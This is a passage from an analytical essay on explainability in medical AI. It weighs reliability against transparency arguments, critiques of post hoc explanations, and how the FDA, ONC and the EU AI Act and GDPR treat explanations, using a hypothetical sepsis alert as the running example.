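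He adds that plausible mechanisms have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the theory. Another paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review gives the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors expected these drugs to prevent deaths after a heart attack, but they caused more deaths.

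London also interprets the asthma case differently. He thinks it shows that the data were inadequate for the question people were asking, and that with fuller treatment records, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He is probably right, but people first had to notice that the records were missing something important, which they did by reading a model.

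Blackman and Veerapen argue more generally that because explainable models are a subset of all possible models, the best explainable model can be at most as accurate as the best model of any kind. This is true, but it has little bearing on what developers should build, because they have limited data and never find the best possible model. Someone free to draw any curve through ten noisy points can hit every one and still predict the eleventh badly, while someone restricted to straight lines might do better. Developers have to measure for each task whether requiring an explainable model reduces accuracy, and Rudin's evidence suggests that for tables of medical facts the loss is often small.

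Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard object to a different step in London's argument. A diagnostic model can be accurate without improving patients' health, and they point out that there was little evidence that even the most accurate systems helped patients. London asks for validated results, so he could accept this objection and insist on trials that track patients' health. Such trials would test readable and opaque models by the same standard, and neither side could say in advance which would do better.

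### Reliability in place of transparency

In *Beyond transparency*, Juan Durán (2025) argues that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. He calls this theory of knowledge computational reliabilism. A nurse who reads a good thermometer knows the patient's temperature in much the same way, whether or not she knows how the thermometer works. Demands for transparency, by contrast, assume that people are justified only if they can show how the output arose.

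People still need grounds for thinking an algorithm is reliable. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an early version of the theory, gave four for computer simulations. Researchers can check the program and compare its results with measurements, test whether the results hold under different assumptions, look at how well similar methods have worked, and draw on expert knowledge. Emily Sullivan similarly says that evidence must link a model to the world.

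In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied the theory to medicine. In their view, a reliable output justifies a doctor in believing the diagnosis, but she still has to deliberate about treatment with the patient's wishes in mind.

It is hard to say what the algorithm is reliable for. Imagine that a model is right about 96% of 950 ordinary patients and 50% of 50 patients with pacemakers. Its overall accuracy is about 94%, so a doctor who relies on that figure for a patient with a pacemaker will greatly overestimate the model's accuracy. Testing the two groups separately would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought of pacemakers. Testers can routinely group patients by age, sex and hospital, but to choose other groups, it helps a great deal to know what the model responds to. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge in *Response to our reviewers* that several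 commentators questioned whether reliabilism could serve as an alternative to transparency. Reliabilism looks more convincing when some transparency is one of its sources of evidence.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes the reasoning behind the views of London and of Durán and Jongsma as a consistency argument that people should judge a model by the same kind of evidence as any other medical intervention. This argument works only if that kind of evidence is as informative about a model as it is about a drug.

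A drug trial covers a defined population, and doctors have to judge whether its results apply to a patient who would not have qualified. They have to make the same judgment about a model, but its input also depends on each hospital's cameras, scanners and record-keeping, whereas a lithium tablet contains the same chemical everywhere. A paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken in a poorly lit hospital in Thailand.

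The staff in Thailand could tell that something was wrong, but the pneumonia networks that had learned to recognise hospitals would have returned a confident score for every X-ray. A hospital that bought one might not have noticed the problem for months. Drugs can fail silently too, as the heartbeat drugs did, but buying a new scanner can change a network's accuracy, whereas it does not change what lithium does.

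Blackman and Veerapen answer that these are faults in the algorithm and its training data, which people can find if developers are open about how they built and tested the algorithm. A doctor can compare her patient with the training population, just as she would with the participants in a trial. They also point out that a model with a sensible explanation can still fail in a new hospital. The difference between models and drugs is therefore mainly a reason to test a model on each hospital's own patients, and again whenever the equipment changes, rather than rely on a single trial before approval, which may be enough for a drug.

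The comparison is also weak because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient, even though she does not know how it works in the brain. She can say that he has bipolar disorder and that the trials included people like him. If a black box recommends lithium, she may know neither how the drug works nor why the software picked it.

A doctor who doesn't know what causes an illness can still explain how she reached the diagnosis, by listing the tests she ran and what they ruled out. Blackman and Veerapen overlook this when they compare black boxes with idiopathic illnesses, whose cause nobody knows. They cite an estimate that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom.

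### Explanations that are not reasons

Other critics agree that reasons would be valuable but deny that current methods supply them. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard distinguish explaining a judgement, which means saying how it was reached, from justifying it, which means showing that it is good. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a similar criticism of explainable AI in health care in 2021. For example, a heat map may correctly show that a network relied on a shadow in the upper left lung, but it does not show whether the shadow is a tumour or an old scar, which is what the radiologist wants to know.

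Babic and colleagues, also in 2021, called post hoc explanations "fool's gold". They argued that a second model fitted to a black box's outputs offers a rationalisation, which satisfies people's wish to question the software without improving their understanding of it.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) answer these critics in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. (Joshua Hatherley is an author of both papers.) They agree that post hoc explanations only approximate what a model does and shouldn't be expected to solve the whole problem. But they think these explanations can still make doctors more accurate and help them predict what the model will do and justify their decisions.

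Their main evidence about accuracy is the trial in which heat maps helped radiologists check X-rays for lung lesions. It is a fair example, though other trials found little or no benefit. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. This bears directly on Babic and colleagues' claim, since someone who can predict such changes has learned something about the model. But in other experiments the benefit depended on the method and the task.

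Their argument about justification is less convincing. They observe that a good justification need not be a person's real reason. A manager may say she is turning down a proposal for lack of money when she is really worried about her own position. If money is short, the justification is sound. They concede that she would still refuse if the money turned up, so nobody can predict what she will do from the reason she gave. A doctor who takes a rationalisation at face value has the same problem. If the software displays high blood pressure as the reason for a warning, the doctor will expect the warning to clear once she treats it, but the warning may remain.

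Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring suggest combining post hoc explanations with what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations, which cover who built the system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring would also include the system's error rates and known weak spots. This would give a doctor much better grounds for her decision, but she could have most of those grounds even if the software didn't explain individual outputs.

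They also take seriously the risk that explanations make people trust software too much. One remedy is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's, or wait thirty seconds for its advice. The apartment-price experiments give some support to the idea that people should judge for themselves first.

### Doctors are opaque too

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people may be holding algorithms to a standard that no human meets. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote their observation that people are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. A radiologist who says she called a lesion malignant because of its ragged edge may have been responding to something else. On this argument, a hospital that accepts her account would need a reason to refuse a heat map that is no less accurate.

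Günther and Kasirzadeh replied by defending the double standard, at least for some situations. In medicine, there are practical reasons to agree with them. Colleagues can question the radiologist, and she has some incentive to act consistently with what she told them. Other doctors can also usually imagine the mistakes she might make, whereas few would have guessed that a network was using a metal token at the edge of an X-ray. One doctor's bad habit affects her own patients, while a model may repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

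Models, however, are easier to test than doctors. Testers can show a model the same X-ray a thousand times in minutes with one detail changed, but a radiologist couldn't judge it afresh each time. Hospitals can fairly demand more evidence about a model than about a doctor, because more evidence is available and more patients depend on the model. That supports heavier testing, but it doesn't show that the model must produce an explanation in words or pictures, which is the one form of evidence where doctors and models have similar faults.

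### Narrower requirements

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments rule out only autonomous black boxes, which decide without a doctor. They complain that many authors write as if using an opaque tool meant obeying it. The complaint is fair, but their own position depends on doctors catching the tool's mistakes. Elsewhere they cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones and can be misled by the inaccurate ones. They use this evidence to argue that explanations won't help doctors correct errors, but it counts equally against relying on doctors to catch them.

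Another possibility is to require explanations for auditors but not at the bedside. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note that an explanation written for someone with a background in computer science may be useful to manufacturers and auditors but give a doctor almost no insight. Auditors can spend weeks on a model and test whether an explanation is correct. This arrangement fits the evidence about who finds faults. However, it requires developers to hand over the model's files, which some developers of skin-cancer classifiers refused to do. It also does not help the doctor with the unusual patient. For that doctor, *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) proposes minimal standards of explainability based on what doctors and others involved in care need.

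A regulator could also demand explanations only where validation is weak. *The Allure of Simplicity* suggests a similar approach, treating opacity as a problem to the extent that it keeps a model from working in new settings or keeps doctors from using it well. Amann and colleagues would instead accept performance alone only where no explanation is possible. A screening tool tested in large trials at many hospitals would need little explanation under the first rule but a good deal under the second.

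The weak-validation rule has a practical limit. For a rare disease with 60 recorded cases, a developer can't properly test a model's accuracy or whether its explanations help doctors. An explanation may still justify rejecting the model, for instance if it shows that the output depends on which clinic sent the scan. A medically sensible explanation is much weaker evidence for accepting it, because a model can use the relevant part of a scan and still get the diagnosis wrong.

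## What laws and regulators require of clinical AI

The United States and the European Union both require developers to disclose information about clinical AI, but they differ on who should get it and what that person should be able to do with it.

A hypothetical neural network monitors hospital patients for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Every hour, it uses a patient's temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and latest blood results to estimate the probability that she will develop sepsis in the next six hours. If the probability is above 30%, it sounds an alarm on a nurse's phone. Hospitals use many similar products.

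### The American test of independent review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In December 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The FDA interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued in January 2026 and reissued with a small correction later that month. Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

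1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its developer intends it to let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

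The fourth criterion is the closest American device law comes to requiring explainable AI, but software that fails it can still be sold as a device if its developer follows the FDA's rules for devices. Networks that read X-rays or photographs of skin fail the first criterion, so they count as devices no matter how well anyone can explain them.

Much depends on what "basis" means. If it means the computation, no doctor could review the basis of a large network's recommendation. The FDA mostly takes it to mean the evidence and information behind the recommendation. It advises developers to tell the clinician, in plain language:

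- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and why they are relevant
- the general method (the FDA lists AI as one possibility), the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The FDA wants this information however complex the software is, even if its workings are a trade secret. It also warns developers against overloading clinicians with detail. The advice is not binding, and developers may make independent review possible in other ways. The FDA says some may need to test their software with users to find out whether it meets the criterion.

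One of the FDA's examples of software that passes is a tool for kidney failure. It compares a patient's records with published practice guidelines, lists treatment options and shows which of the guidelines' conditions the patient meets. A doctor can work out the same list from the guidelines without the software. The doctor could check the short pneumonia scoring rule in much the same way, by adding up the points.

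In another example, closer to a neural network, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram, using her medical record and the radiologist's report. It fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't tell which information it considered, how independent and varied the training and validation data were, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. The developer could fix all three problems by disclosing more, and the FDA does not object that the algorithm is too complicated to follow.

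A large network could therefore pass on paper if it worked from medical records, offered options for a decision that wasn't urgent and came with the right disclosures. The hardest disclosure to supply would be the list of key variables. The developer would probably produce it with a method such as SHAP, and the FDA sets no standard for how faithful the list must be. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a model can use a feature whose SHAP value is zero, so a list that a regulator accepts could still mislead a doctor.

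The FDA also says clinicians benefit from understanding how the software's logic was applied to the patient. Its examples include matching the patient's data to a guideline and comparing the data with a reference database. Developers can show those steps on a screen, but have no comparable steps to show for most large networks.

A language model would have more trouble, because its developer would have to describe a vast body of training text well enough for a doctor to judge whether the text represents her patients. A model that directs her to a passage in a guideline has a better chance, since she can read the passage herself, but she would then be reviewing the guideline and not the model. As the law firm Covington (2026) points out, the FDA does not explain how products such as chatbots for doctors could meet the criteria, though the firm exaggerates when it calls the guidance silent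 on AI.

### When there is no time to check

The sepsis alert is a device. The FDA uses a very similar product as an example. It says that product fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive instead of supporting the doctor's judgement, and fails the fourth because the decision is urgent. The hourly readings are also a problem under the first criterion, since the FDA treats hourly measurements of heart rate and blood oxygen as a pattern.

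The FDA's reasoning about urgency is based on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The bias gets worse when people have too little time to consider other information properly. Replacing the network with a four-line scoring rule would therefore not exempt the alert, even if the nurse could see every line.

FDA staff gave another example at an online meeting in March 2026 (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). If software uses a few ordinary measurements to predict a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, provided only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, it fails the fourth criterion. Both versions could use the same kind of model, but doctors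 have less time to question the 24-hour prediction.

This is a sensible way to treat explanations, given how often clinicians in the trials followed wrong advice. But it is hard to decide what counts as urgent, and Covington notes that the FDA has not defined it.

Once the alert counts as a device, the company has to meet the FDA's requirements for safety and effectiveness, but it does not have to show that anyone understands how the network computes its scores. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint, nonbinding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as how clearly the right information reaches the people who need it, including a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. That qualification allows for devices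 whose logic nobody can supply.

### The rise and removal of model cards

A second American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has regulated predictive tools through the software that holds patients' records. ONC certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

HTI-1, a rule ONC adopted in 2024, required developers of certified software to provide a "model card" for each predictive tool they supplied. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the contents: the tool's output, its intended uses, uses it was not meant for, and descriptions of the training and test data. The software had to give users access to a plain-language version. A hospital using the sepsis alert could have learned from the card whose records the network was trained on,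 but not why it sounded an alarm for a particular patient.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the requirement as part of a larger deregulatory rule, HTI-5. The California Department of Justice (2026) objected, and its letter lists ONC's four reasons:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards.
- The savings and other benefits that ONC expected have not appeared.
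- Other technology companies working in health care do not have to provide cards, so oversight is inconsistent.
- Removing the requirement would reduce costs and encourage innovation.

ONC added that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a card's entries. California replied that its inquiry, begun in 2022, had found that hospitals could not see how vendors had built their tools and relied on the vendors' assurances that the tools were fair. It also cited a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. California argued that ONC should improve the cards if they were hard to use. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), the American Hospital Association also wanted ONC to keep the requirement.

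The two sides were largely talking about different readers. A nurse responding to an alarm will not stop to read about training data, so ONC may well be right about clinicians. But a hospital needs that information when deciding whether to buy the alert, and one careful reading could affect thousands of patients. Neither side had good evidence that the cards changed care. The requirement had been in force for only about a year, and the survey measured what a coalition's members wanted.

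California's letter also cites a 2021 study in which Wong and colleagues tested a widely used proprietary sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it missed about two thirds of those who developed sepsis. The model was a logistic regression, which people can read, but hospitals could not read this one because the company kept it secret. Even with the full formula, they would have needed an outside test to learn how many of their patients it would miss.

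The definition of explainability in this dispute is also unusually weak. According to California, ONC had described explainability as developers' ability to explain in plain language how they intend people to use their models, which a company could do even for a network whose workings nobody understood.

ONC published the final rule on October 28, 2026, effective December 28. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC dropped 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but still removed the model-card requirement and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers may still owe hospitals information under their contracts, and FDA and anti-discrimination rules continue to apply.

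Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has left open the possibility of returning to AI oversight in a later rule. For now, a hospital that wants a model card for its sepsis alert may have to negotiate for one.

### Interpreting outputs under the European AI Act

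The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including medical devices that an independent body must assess before they go on sale. The sepsis alert would count as high-risk because European device rules require such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployers, in this case hospitals, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Suppose the alert gives a patient a 42% risk. A nurse can interpret this correctly if she knows that about 42 in 100 patients with that score develop sepsis, and that the score is less reliable after major surgery. She can learn both facts from good test results, without an account of the network's calculations.

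The developer's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the data used to train it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", which seems to allow systems that have no such ability.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. "Understand" here means knowing what the system can and can't do. A nurse could meet that standard if she knew when to distrust the alert, even if she didn't know how it worked.

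The European and American approaches differ most over urgency. When a nurse has little time to act on an alert, the FDA treats that as a reason to think she cannot check it, so it regulates the alert as a device. The AI Act also regulates the alert, but under the Act she should be able to disregard it even in an emergency.

None of these duties applies to makers of medical devices yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to August 2, 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act's annex for products exempt from most of its direct requirements. If legislators adopt that proposal, Articles 13 and 14 will affect the sepsis alert only to the extent that the EU writes similar duties into its device rules.

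### What a patient can ask for

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient could not normally use Article 86 to ask about the sepsis alert.

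The one likely exception is emergency patient triage. Annex III includes systems for it, so the right might apply if an emergency department used the alert to decide whom to treat first. Even then, the hospital might only have to say that the alert had put the patient in a lower-priority group and that a nurse had agreed because the patient's blood pressure was normal.

The EU's data protection regulation gives people a different right, to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes certain decisions about them entirely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result.

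The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

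The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. A hospital could produce such an explanation for the sepsis alert without understanding the network. Suppose the patient with the 42% risk has a blood lactate of 3.1, which is high. The hospital changes the value to 1.5 and reruns the network, and the risk falls to 24%, below the alarm's cut-off. It can truthfully tell her that the alarm would not have sounded if her lactate had been 1.5 and everything else the same. She still wouldn't know what the network would have done if her temperature had been lower, and she might wrongly conclude that lactate matters most, as people did with similar explanations in Xuan and colleagues' study.

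The ruling probably doesn't cover the alert if a nurse judges each case for herself, because the decision is then not fully automated. But the court had held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A hospital that starts treatment whenever the alert goes off would find it harder to argue that the nurse made the decision.

### Whether any rule requires understanding the computation

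None of these laws or guidelines requires anyone to understand how a trained network turns its inputs into an output. They mostly concern the network's purpose, data, performance and limits, all of which developers can describe without that understanding.

The AI Act comes closer in its rules on the technical documentation that developers prepare for regulators. This documentation must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. For the sepsis alert, the company could describe the network's structure and training even if it could not say how the trained network works.

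The Act also lets the independent body that assesses a device ask for the trained model, including its relevant parameters, but only after exhausting other reasonable ways of checking that the device meets the requirements. With this access, assessors could run the kind of tests that exposed the side labels in COVID-19 X-rays. The provision gives them a right to examine the model but doesn't require them to explain it, and it would no longer apply directly if medical devices moved to the other part of the annex.

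Two of the texts do call for information about how a particular output arose. The FDA wants clinicians to know the key variables behind a recommendation, and the Court of Justice requires an account of the principles actually applied. The court's standard is stricter because the word "actually" rules out an explanation that is merely plausible. If the ruling applied to He and colleagues' insulin software, a hospital could not safely rely on the software's edited explanations without checking that they matched what the network had done.
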